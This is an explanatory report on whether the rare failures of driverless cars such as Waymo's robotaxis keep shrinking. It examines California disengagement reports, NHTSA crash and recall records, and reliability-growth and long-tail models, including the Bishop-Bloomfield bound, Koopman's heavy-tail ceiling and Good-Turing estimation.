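# Disengagement and Crash Rates of Driverless Cars as Evidence on Whether Rare Failures Shrink

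## How driverless cars are tested and how their failures are recorded

A driverless car can operate with nobody at the wheel because its automated driving system, a combination of hardware and software, does the whole driving task. Google began the best-known project in 2009, as Baron recounts in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, and its successor, Waymo, opened a public taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. American regulators require companies to report many of the cars' failures, so there is now an unusually long public record of AI systems failing in the physical world, rarely but sometimes badly.

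Do the unexpected failures in that record become steadily rarer as the systems improve, or does each new city, kind of weather and type of road bring new ones? Waymo reports that in 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from every California freeway as an "imminent hazard", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

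One view is that failures keep falling as driverless cars cover more miles, because engineers find and fix faults. The rival view is that new kinds of failure keep appearing, because every expansion exposes the cars to situations nobody prepared them for. The public records probably can't be used to settle the question, because regulators and companies designed them to catch defects and count crashes, and none of them distinguish new kinds of failure from old ones.

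### Levels, domains and permits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same scale and briefly defines each level in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both at once. In both cases the human driver has to stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take back control when the system asks. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a limited set of conditions, and anyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 5 system would do the same everywhere, but nobody has deployed one. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute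 for Highway Safety, describe Level 4 as the highest level companies run today, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

The "limited set of conditions" is called the operational design domain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the state's current testing rules, defines it as the operating conditions for which the maker specifically designed the system, including weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, so its crash record provides no evidence about how its cars handle snow. A company's domain can also change, as Waymo's did in November 2025, when it began selling freeway rides. That month the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California,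 according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Such changes make trends in failure rates harder to interpret. A company can lower its rate by improving the software or by keeping its cars away from hard conditions, and it can raise the rate by expanding, even if the software is improving.

California matters most to the record because most of the crash reports come from there. A company first tests with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the system and takes over when it errs. It then tests with the seat empty, and only after that may it apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out this sequence and its requirements, which are 50,000 miles of testing per phase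 for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy truck, and a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The state had no such mileage requirements before April 2026. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that had received one for driverless testing, and named Waymo as the only driverless operator with a deployment permit.

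Companies need a further approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge fares. The public may ride in test cars, but only for free. The commission set its criteria for paid rides in a 2020 decision, which it cited when it approved a Waymo filing in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Fifty thousand miles is a small sample for rare events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A driverless car that crashed at the same rate would have about a five in six chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The test phase can expose a system that drives badly every day, but evidence about rare failures has to come from cars already in service.

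Even in paid service, remote staff may give a Level 4 car advice on situations the system cannot manage alone. This is called remote assistance, and the car still does the driving, whereas a remote driver would steer and brake it in real time.

### The long tail and the meaning of "surprise"

A few situations, such as following another car or stopping at a red light, account for nearly all the miles people drive. The long tail is the thousands of other situations, such as a loose horse on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, that are each very rare but together make up a real share of driving.

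Suppose that 20 common situations fill 99 miles in every 100, and that the remaining mile contains one of 10,000 equally likely rare situations. Each rare situation then comes up once in a million miles on average. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a rare situation about twice a week, but would meet any particular one only about once a century. A fleet covers miles much faster, and would meet about 63% of the rare situations in its first million miles and practically all of them within ten million. If engineers fixed each one after the first encounter, new failures would eventually stop.

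If there are another 10,000 situations that are a hundred times rarer, each arising once in 100 million miles, the fleet will have met only about 950 of them after ten million miles. It will still meet a new situation about once every 11,000 miles. That is about a hundredfold improvement on the starting rate of once every 100 miles, but the rate then falls only slowly over the next tens of millions of miles. The same fleet can therefore seem to support either view of whether rare failures shrink, depending on when it is measured and how many very rare situations there are. Driving in a new city or on a new type of road adds more situations.

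Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company says that at that volume hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, "happen regularly." It argues that its crash rate would not be so low if the system could not handle many of them. This is a fair argument about uncommon situations that a large fleet still meets regularly, but it is weaker for those so rare that even a large fleet has hardly met them.

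"Surprise" can mean different kinds of events, and the two views make different predictions about each. A new kind of failure is a mishandled situation of a type not seen before in that fleet. A clear example is the October 2021 crash in which a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA, as quoted in the California Assembly briefing, traced the crash to tiny rounding discrepancies in the car's arithmetic. A diagnostic check could misread such a discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the impact.

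A new kind of failure suggests that the list of hazards was incomplete. When a known failure recurs, the company has usually tried to fix it already, so the repeat suggests that the fix did not carry over to the next case. For example, Waymo cars entered a closed freeway work zone in November 2026, after the company had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

Some crashes could not have been avoided by any driver, such as when a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind. These crashes are common and provide little evidence about the software. Teoh and colleagues found that Level 4 vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor in their crashes. But the software can still contribute to a crash in which the car is hit from behind. NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, over hard braking that had led to several rear-end collisions,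 and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise issued a software recall.

California's rules contain a version of the distinction between new and repeated failures. A company's safety case may have to describe how its testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". Telling new failures from repeated ones takes judgement, because it depends on how finely each failure is described. If a car enters a closed ramp one month and a coned-off lane the next, the second failure could be counted as either new or a repeat. A company that wants to show progress will classify such cases differently from a critic who wants to deny it.

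### Four public records

California's disengagement reports are the oldest of the four. From 2014 until the state dropped the requirement in April 2026, every company with a testing permit had to file a yearly report of the times automated driving ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. In practice, according to the California DMV's reasons for the new rules, companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

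The reports cover only test miles on California's public roads. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the last full year, December 2024 to November 2025, and lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, and all driving under a deployment permit. The last exclusion is the most serious, because a car's failures no longer appear in the reports once it moves from testing into commercial service. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California Assembly briefing, or about 22 million a year, compared with 9 million test miles a year for all companies together.

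The federal crash file starts in 2021, when NHTSA issued its Standing General Order. The order requires named companies (106 in 2026) to report crashes on publicly accessible roads if the automated system was running at any point from 30 seconds before the impact to its end. A "crash" means any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Impacts between other parties also count if the car's behaviour allegedly contributed. For an automated driving system, a company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or whatever the damage if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or did the striking.

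That $1,000 threshold took effect on 16 June 2025. Earlier versions of the order covered practically any contact, so companies filed many reports. Teoh and colleagues manually reviewed the Level 4 entries from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, since several companies had often reported the same one. They then excluded about a quarter of these because the event was off the public road, happened under manual driving, or was not really a crash (a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, for instance). They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. NHTSA raised the threshold partly to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. Any drop in the raw number of reports after mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence that the driving improved.

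The order covers both testing and commercial service nationwide, but it does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) states that the agency wants early warning of defects and did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency also declined to collect reports of near misses. Waymo says that the work-zone incidents behind the freeway ban involved no collisions or injuries. If that is right, they would not appear in the federal crash file.

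Mileage figures have to come mostly from the companies, and only Waymo publishes enough of them to use. Its rider-only miles are those driven with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger, so they exclude testing with a safety driver. Waymo takes its crash counts from its own federal reports and includes crashes regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked. Its human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, covers surface streets only. The total mileage comes from five metropolitan areas, with nearly nine-tenths from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By November 2026 the service had also reached San Diego and more than ten other cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Mileage is needed to interpret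 crash counts. The same article reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

Recalls are the fourth record. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, and for a driverless fleet the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars go. A recall doesn't require a crash. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses with their red lights flashing. The number of vehicles in a recall mainly reflects the size of the fleet (Pony.ai's, after the rounding error, covered three cars), and the notices don't include miles driven. But one notice often groups many incidents under a single description of the fault, so recalls are the closest thing to a public list of kinds of failure.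 The list omits faults that engineers correct before anyone decides they amount to a safety defect.

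## The case that failures fall steadily with miles and better software

When a driverless car misjudges a junction, the company can correct the software in every car it runs, whereas a human driver's mistake teaches only that driver. People who expect rare failures to keep shrinking rely mainly on this difference. Waymo (2023) said its software learns from events across the whole fleet, and compared this to a person learning automatically from other people's experiences on the road.

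Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company corrects poor driving. If a car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, a model called the Critic flags the braking as poor when it reviews the fleet's driving logs. Waymo generates better responses to the same event, trains the driving software on them and runs the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. The company sends the new version to the cars only after a safety review. Between these fixes, the software also practises in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

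Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this cycle a "data flywheel" and credits it with letting a Level 4 system "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios." In March 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* that the company had moved on from research to scaling up. "I don't see today any limitations or any gaps in the core technology," he said. But he also said that a lot of engineering remained and that freeways still had a long tail of rare and dangerous events.

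Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote Waymo's ten lessons, argues that the company's software improves because Waymo has a large driverless fleet and a disciplined way of learning from it. Waymo doesn't claim that bigger AI models would be enough by themselves. Even the best ones "still hallucinate", Thirumalai says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

### The march of nines

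Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described steady progress as "a march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine and a system that works 99% of the time has two, so each further nine cuts failures tenfold. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

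Karpathy meant this partly as a warning. Around 2014 he took a demonstration ride in a Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the product was close. Dolgov similarly said that the early nines are easy to reach: an off-the-shelf model for images and text, retrained to produce driving paths, will drive "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions and still be orders of magnitude short of what a driverless service needs. Although Karpathy supports the idea that failures keep falling, he told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done, that remote staff were probably more involved than passengers realise, and that moving from one environment to another would still take work. He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

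Karpathy didn't say whether his nines are per mile, per trip or per some other unit. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in one injury crash every 265,000 miles, which is a little over five nines if the unit is a mile and a failure is an injury crash. A system that starts at one failure in ten miles would need about four and a half more nines to match them, which would take seven to eleven years at Tesla's pace.

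It is also unclear whether each nine takes the same amount of work. According to a machine-generated summary on the site Summify, Dolgov said in 2026 that each further nine takes an order of magnitude more effort. If the summary is accurate, he is much less optimistic than Karpathy about how much work progress takes, because a company with a constant budget would then improve more and more slowly.

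### The power law of reliability growth

Engineers were measuring reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as they find and remove its faults, long before driverless cars. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military tests equipment, explains the usual pattern. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so early fixes reduce the failure rate more than later ones.

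In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a regularity in tests of aircraft accessories. When he plotted cumulative failures against cumulative test time, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow turned this into a statistical model in 1974, and it became the standard one in American defence testing. In the notation of NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, and with miles in place of hours, the expected number of failures after T miles is

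M(T) = aT^b

where a sets the scale and b sets the shape. The failure rate at that point is the slope of the curve, abT^(b−1). If b is 1, the rate never changes. If b is below 1, the rate falls as miles accumulate, and if b is above 1 the system is getting worse.

A fleet with b = 0.5 that has 100 failures in its first million miles will have had about 316 by ten million miles and 1,000 by 100 million. Its failure rates at those three points are 50, 16 and 5 per million miles, so ten times the miles cuts the rate by a factor of about 3.2. This is an ordinary rate of improvement, since NIST gives typical industrial values that correspond to a b between 0.4 and 0.7, or a cut by a factor of between two and four.

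The total number of failures keeps rising, and the weekly number may rise too. If the same fleet drives 100,000 miles a week at the start and four million a week at the end, its weekly failures go from five to 20, even though failures per mile have fallen by 90%. Incidents can therefore appear in the news more often while the cars steadily improve.

Under the power law, improvement from miles alone would also be slow. With b = 0.5, each further nine takes a hundred times as many miles. Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, so it would reach the next nine at about 27 billion. Even at ten million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years. To match Karpathy's pace, Waymo's software would also have to improve faster than the accumulated miles would suggest, for example through larger driving models. The more careful proponents of this view therefore talk about better software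 as well as miles.

Engineers fit the curve to past failures, and there is no mathematical reason for it to continue. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes fitting models of this family to California's disengagement reports. But the National Research Council warned that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use. In its example, engineers test a system at low temperatures and fix the faults they find, but its reliability may drop when they test it at high temperatures, even though it has fewer faults than before.

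### A limit on the failures that remain

The power law extrapolates from past failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield instead asked how unreliable a system could still be after a given amount of use if engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure.

Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it has caused none in T miles, and so is still in the software, is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T miles is the rate multiplied by that chance:

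λe^(−λT)

This is small when λ is large, because engineers will almost certainly have found the fault. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. To find the worst case in between, differentiate with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λT)(1 − λT). This is zero when λ = 1/T. The most dangerous fault is therefore one that causes a failure about once in the distance the fleet has already driven, and putting λ = 1/T back into the expression shows that it contributes 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that on average, so N faults together contribute at most

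N/(eT)

With 1,000 faults and 100 million miles, the limit is about 3.7 failures per million miles. After a billion miles it is 0.37. (The similarity to the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles of human drivers is a coincidence, and most failures would injure nobody.)

Bishop and Bloomfield called the result surprising because it allows a long-term prediction without any failure data. The limit is pessimistic, because a system reaches it only if every fault has the worst possible rate. In the earlier long-tail example, with 20,000 rare situations that the fleet mishandles when it first meets them, the formula gives a limit of 736 failures per million miles after ten million miles, but the fleet would actually have about 90. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a tighter limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming a realistic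 spread of fault rates.

The weak point is N, the number of faults, which is hard to estimate. Bishop and Bloomfield proposed estimating it from measures such as the size of the program, and for some of their data they used 1.5 times the number of known faults. Neither method works well for a neural network, because it isn't clear what would count as a single fault. If a driverless car has 100,000 faults instead of 1,000, the limit after 100 million miles rises to about 370 failures per million miles. Bishop and Bloomfield note that if there were infinitely many, infinitely small faults, fixing them would not lower the failure rate at all. Much of the disagreement about driverless cars is about how large N is and how much each expansion adds to it.

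### The assumptions and their defence

The N/(eT) limit depends on several assumptions:

- The fleet drives in the same mix of conditions throughout, so each fault keeps the same failure rate.
- Engineers notice every failure, trace it to its fault and correct it at once.
- Each correction works, introduces no new faults and leaves the failure rates of the other faults unchanged.

Waymo has put most effort into defending the claim that its fixes work. Its *Simulation City* (2021) describes how the company uses simulation to validate new software and to test how its system would have handled past fatal crashes. Waymo simulates traffic that responds to its car, arguing that the vehicles in a replayed recording don't react when the software does something new. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant update.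 The cars also have a separate system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one, even if a faulty update produced it.

The theory still works if some fixes introduce new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield show that such a fault obeys the same limit, counted from the date of the correction, so its effect fades with further use. They checked this against an experiment with 31 known faults. One faulty correction caused a failure much earlier than the theory allowed, but had little effect on reliability afterwards.

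Driverless cars are a harder case because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas a conventional fix changes a few lines of code. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a falling trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. The latest update could have made the system much worse, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure. They suggest that simulator tests and libraries of past problems might support the claim that each update is safer than the last, but they call a sound argument for it "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

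Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept retraining as a kind of repair but warn that evidence from an earlier version may no longer be valid. This would badly damage the steady-fall view in the extreme case where a company released an entirely new system every 20 million miles and nothing carried over, because T would never exceed 20 million. With 1,000 faults, the limit would then stay above 18 failures per million miles, compared with about 1.4 at Waymo's actual total of 271 million miles. Much of the old competence surely carries over, but how much depends on the quality of the tests before each release.

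Those tests depend on the simulator. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned the use of AI-generated worlds: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied with its safety record. That record is good evidence that the cars are safe overall, but it can't show whether the simulator would catch a particular bad fix. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic also all derive from one large model, which Waymo presents as a strength. If that model misunderstands some kind of scene, all three could share the mistake.

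Waymo has a weaker defence for the assumption that engineers find and correct every fault. The Critic examines the fleet's driving, and riders and local people also report problems, but a company can notice a failure and still not fix its cause. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for this by multiplying the limit by the average number of failures it takes before engineers correct a fault. If it takes three, the limit in the earlier example rises from 3.7 to 11 failures per million miles. For some faults the number is greater than one, since Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones again months after the company tried to fix the problem.

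Hardly anyone defends the assumption that conditions stay the same, because the companies aim to expand into new places. In February 2019 Waymo reported that its disengagement rate in California had halved in a year while its test miles there more than tripled. It argued that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing", because each amounted to finding and solving a problem.

The theory partly supports this optimism. Bishop and Bloomfield found that if software moves between separate modes of use, each with its own faults, its failure rate would jump whenever it enters a new mode and then fall. Suppose 1,000 faults are spread equally over five cities, with none in common. Once the fleet has driven 20 million miles in each city, the limit on the failure rate is 3.7 per million miles everywhere, the same as if it had driven 100 million miles in one place. But after a million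 miles in the newest city, the limit there is 74 per million miles. Real cities share most of their faults, so the jump should be smaller.

Something similar happened with a Brazilian telephone exchange system in their data. Its reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the theory required, but it dropped after long use, apparently because the makers were installing the equipment at new sites with different configurations and patterns of use. This is their closest case to a robotaxi company expanding into new cities.

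Waymo tries to make the jumps smaller by applying its acceptance criteria before it enters a new area or updates its software, and by simulating rare events before its cars meet them. It also uses a model built with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to interpret scenes that its driving data hardly covers. In Waymo's example, the model can prompt the car to take another route when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even though the lane beside it is clear. But Waymo also concedes that driving without a human "reveals novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over." This means that some faults in each new place will come to light only after the cars are driving there alone.

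### What the records should show

A steady fall in failures should look different in each public record. In California's disengagement reports, the clearest sign would be a rate per mile that falls in a roughly straight line when plotted against total miles driven, with both axes logarithmic. The rate might rise for a while after a company moves its tests to harder streets, but the rise should fade as the miles accumulate.

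Waymo's total crash rate should also fall, then level off once most of the remaining crashes are ones that no driver could have avoided. The rate of crashes to which the Waymo car contributed should keep falling for longer. Crash rates may start higher in new cities than in old ones, but should then converge. The federal crash file alone isn't enough to test any of this, because it doesn't include mileage.

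Recalls should accumulate more slowly than miles. With b = 0.5, doubling the miles raises the total number of faults found by about 40%, compared with 100% if new faults appeared at a constant rate. A single company probably has too few recalls to tell these apart reliably, so the content of the recall notices is a better guide than their number. The situations they describe should become more obscure over time, and few notices should involve a fault that an earlier recall was supposed to have fixed.

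The hardest test comes when a fleet enters new conditions, because both views expect failures to rise then. If the steady-fall view is right, each rise should be smaller and shorter than the last, because fixes made in Phoenix also help in San Diego. But if the tenth city brings as many new kinds of failure per million miles as the third did, expansion is adding faults about as fast as engineers remove them, and the N/(eT) limit need not fall.

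## The case that new conditions keep producing new failures

Philip Koopman, who questioned Waymo's use of AI-generated worlds, worries that rare situations come in so many kinds that fixing faults hardly changes the overall failure rate. He doesn't deny that fixes work when there are few faults. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, thinks AI systems handle unfamiliar situations badly because they can't reason about context. The engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that a rare event is hard to learn from even after a fleet has encountered it.

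### The heavy tail safety ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary fleets that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, it has met each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers have fixed them all. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, it has met only 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average gap between surprises from a million miles to 1.01 million.

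The two fleets would look alike at first. After ten million miles, each would have had about ten failures, nearly all different. By 100 million miles, the first fleet's failure rate would have dropped by nearly two-thirds, while the second's would have dropped by a tenth of a percent. The N/(eT) limit holds for both fleets, but after a billion miles it still allows the second fleet 37 failures per million miles, far more than that fleet ever had.

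Koopman named this problem the "heavy tail safety ceiling" ("heavy tail" is another term for the long tail). His 2018 summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, said only that such a tail "could" prevent a company from reaching acceptable safety by driving and fixing the failures it finds. One of his NASA slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is firmer in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he defines edge cases as anything under-represented in the training data and treats their number as infinite for practical purposes. He thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all.

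He gives two main reasons. The first is that ordinary things combine in unusual ways. If a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are arranged. There are 161,700 ways to choose three elements from a hundred, so there are quickly too many possible situations for any fleet to cover.

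Most of those combinations probably need no special treatment, though. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, separate corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, from edge cases, which are rare and need specific design work. An icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian is a corner case, but it isn't an edge case if the car can already cope with it. The number of combinations is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults, because a system that generalises well could have far fewer faults.

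Koopman's second reason is that a fix may not work. He cites a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that errors are harder to remove from a single model that learns the whole driving task, though he admits this is speculation. In *Weekly News*, he and his co-author Jun describe a pattern in which Waymo says it has solved a problem, then concedes further problems and finally issues a recall.

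Some edge cases are local. Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh include chairs that residents leave in the road to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Koopman, Kane and Black add that a change of city or season alters which corner cases come up in testing, so engineers in different places leave different edge cases unresolved. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, warns that any change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Basic abilities, such as stopping at red lights, should still carry over from one state to another.

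### How quickly new situations run out

Koopman's two fleets are extreme cases. A more realistic model has a few common kinds of situation and then a gradually thinning tail of rarer ones. Suppose that engineers rank every kind of unusual situation from the most common to the rarest, and that the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to

k^(−s)

The exponent s sets how thin the tail is. If s is 2, the tenth most common kind comes up a hundredth as often as the first. If s is 1.1, it comes up about a thirteenth as often, so the rare kinds matter much more. The exponent must be above 1, because otherwise the frequencies of an endless list would add up to infinity.

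After n encounters, a fleet has probably met every kind whose frequency is above about 1/n. Those are the kinds with ranks up to roughly n^(1/s). The combined frequency of all the kinds beyond some rank K is roughly proportional to K^(1−s). Putting K = n^(1/s) into that expression gives the chance that the next situation is of a kind the fleet has never met, which is proportional to

n^(1/s − 1)

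With s = 2, the chance falls as n^(−1/2), so ten times the experience cuts it by a factor of 3.2. With s = 1.1, it falls as n^(−1/11), and ten times the experience cuts it by a factor of only about 1.2. To halve the chance, a fleet needs four times the experience in the first case and 2,048 times in the second.

In this model, the number of kinds a fleet has met grows as n^(1/s). If the fleet mishandles each kind once and engineers then fix it, total failures follow the power law of reliability growth with b = 1/s. NIST's typical industrial values of b, from 0.4 to 0.7, correspond to an s between 2.5 and about 1.4. An s of 1.1 gives a b of 0.91, at which the failure rate hardly improves. People who expect failures to fall steadily are in effect assuming a fairly large s, while Koopman is assuming that s is close to 1.

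In the model, an s of 1.1 is extreme. After a million encounters, the next one would still have almost a one in three chance of being new, compared with about one in 1,450 if s is 2. Driving as a whole can't be like that, but its rare situations might be. The exponent may also differ between common and rare situations, so an estimate of s from common ones could be badly wrong for the rare ones.

There is little direct evidence about s. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one family of power laws fits the behaviour of human-driven and automated vehicles, including in rare dangerous events, in data from several continents. But we can't infer how many kinds of situation exist from a power law for how vehicles move.

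In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman also argues that each tenfold increase in fleet size will turn a new set of oddities into regular problems. A fleet of ten cars can get by if it avoids hitting things, a fleet of a hundred starts to meet wet concrete and towed vehicles, and a fleet of a million meets one-in-a-million situations all the time. This seems right, but it is weak evidence for his side because the optimists should expect it too. If a fleet has met 100 kinds of situation and its total experience then grows tenfold, it will meet about 216 more kinds if s is 2 and about 711 more if s is 1.1, where s is the exponent for how steeply frequency falls from common situations to rare ones. New problems appear in both cases, so only their number relative to miles driven distinguishes the two.

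### Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

A company can estimate its chance of meeting something new without knowing s. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains n observations, and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

An observation would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log only if nothing else in the log is of the same kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is f₁/n.

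Suppose a company logs 1,000 unusual situations and sorts them into 44 kinds, 22 of which came up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind is 22/1,000, or 2.2%. The log also gives a rough value for s, because in the power-law model about 1/s of the kinds in a long log have come up only once. Here that share is half, so s is about 2. If s were 1.1, a log of 1,000 situations would contain about 660 kinds, about 600 of them seen only once, and the chance of a new kind would be about 60%.

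Waymo probably has the logs to do this calculation, but outsiders can't do it properly from the public records. Even with the logs, the answer would depend on how finely staff sort the situations, since splitting one kind into two can raise f₁.

The method also assumes that observations are independent, and Koopman, Kane and Black explain why driverless cars break this assumption. A flood, a blizzard or Halloween costumes can present many cars with the same unusual condition on one night. If 50 cars meet the same flooded street, the log contains 50 floods and f₁ doesn't count them, even though the fleet has had only one encounter. Analysts would have to count the flood as one event. When every car runs the same software and a storm reaches all of them at once, a single fault can also cause dozens of failures before anyone has written a fix.

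### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The calculations so far assume that one encounter is enough to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why it may not be. At each step in training deep-learning software, the training program calculates how to adjust the model's parameters for each example in a batch, then applies the average adjustment. Liu and Feng consider cases where only safety-critical examples are informative and ordinary ones add only noise.

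If p is the share of training examples that are safety-critical, their rarity can be defined as r = −log₁₀ p. A proof shows that the variance of the estimated adjustment to the driving program is at least 10^r times what it would be if the program kept only the contributions of the critical examples. For events that make up one example in a million, r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. Only about one in a thousand random batches of 1,000 examples would contain a critical one. The problem grows as driving improves, because a safer fleet has fewer critical events to learn from.

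Making critical events half as common doubles the minimum ratio, because 10^r is 1/p, so the exponential growth in variance that Liu and Feng describe is less severe than it sounds. Their proof also assumes that ordinary examples call for adjustments as large as critical ones do. They think this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. The assumption is probably much less accurate for software that already drives well, because such software has little left to learn from ordinary examples.

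The curse of rarity is still a problem in object recognition. Liu and Feng report that ordinary data can outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing training data work only for ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

Liu and Feng also disagree with Koopman about the cause. In a 2022 preprint, they described the long-tail challenge in the usual way, as handling "seemingly endless" unlikely events. By 2024 they held that whether the distribution has a long tail is "not essential", because rarity alone makes learning hard. If they are right, even Koopman's first fleet, with its 100 kinds of surprise, might struggle.

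How much this affects the trend depends on how many examples each fix needs. With s = 2, if a fleet has to encounter a situation 100 times before the software can handle it, the share of situations it can't yet handle is about 11 times larger than if one encounter were enough. But that share still falls by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in experience. Slow learning therefore delays the improvement but doesn't stop it, unless learning gets even slower as the remaining events become rarer.

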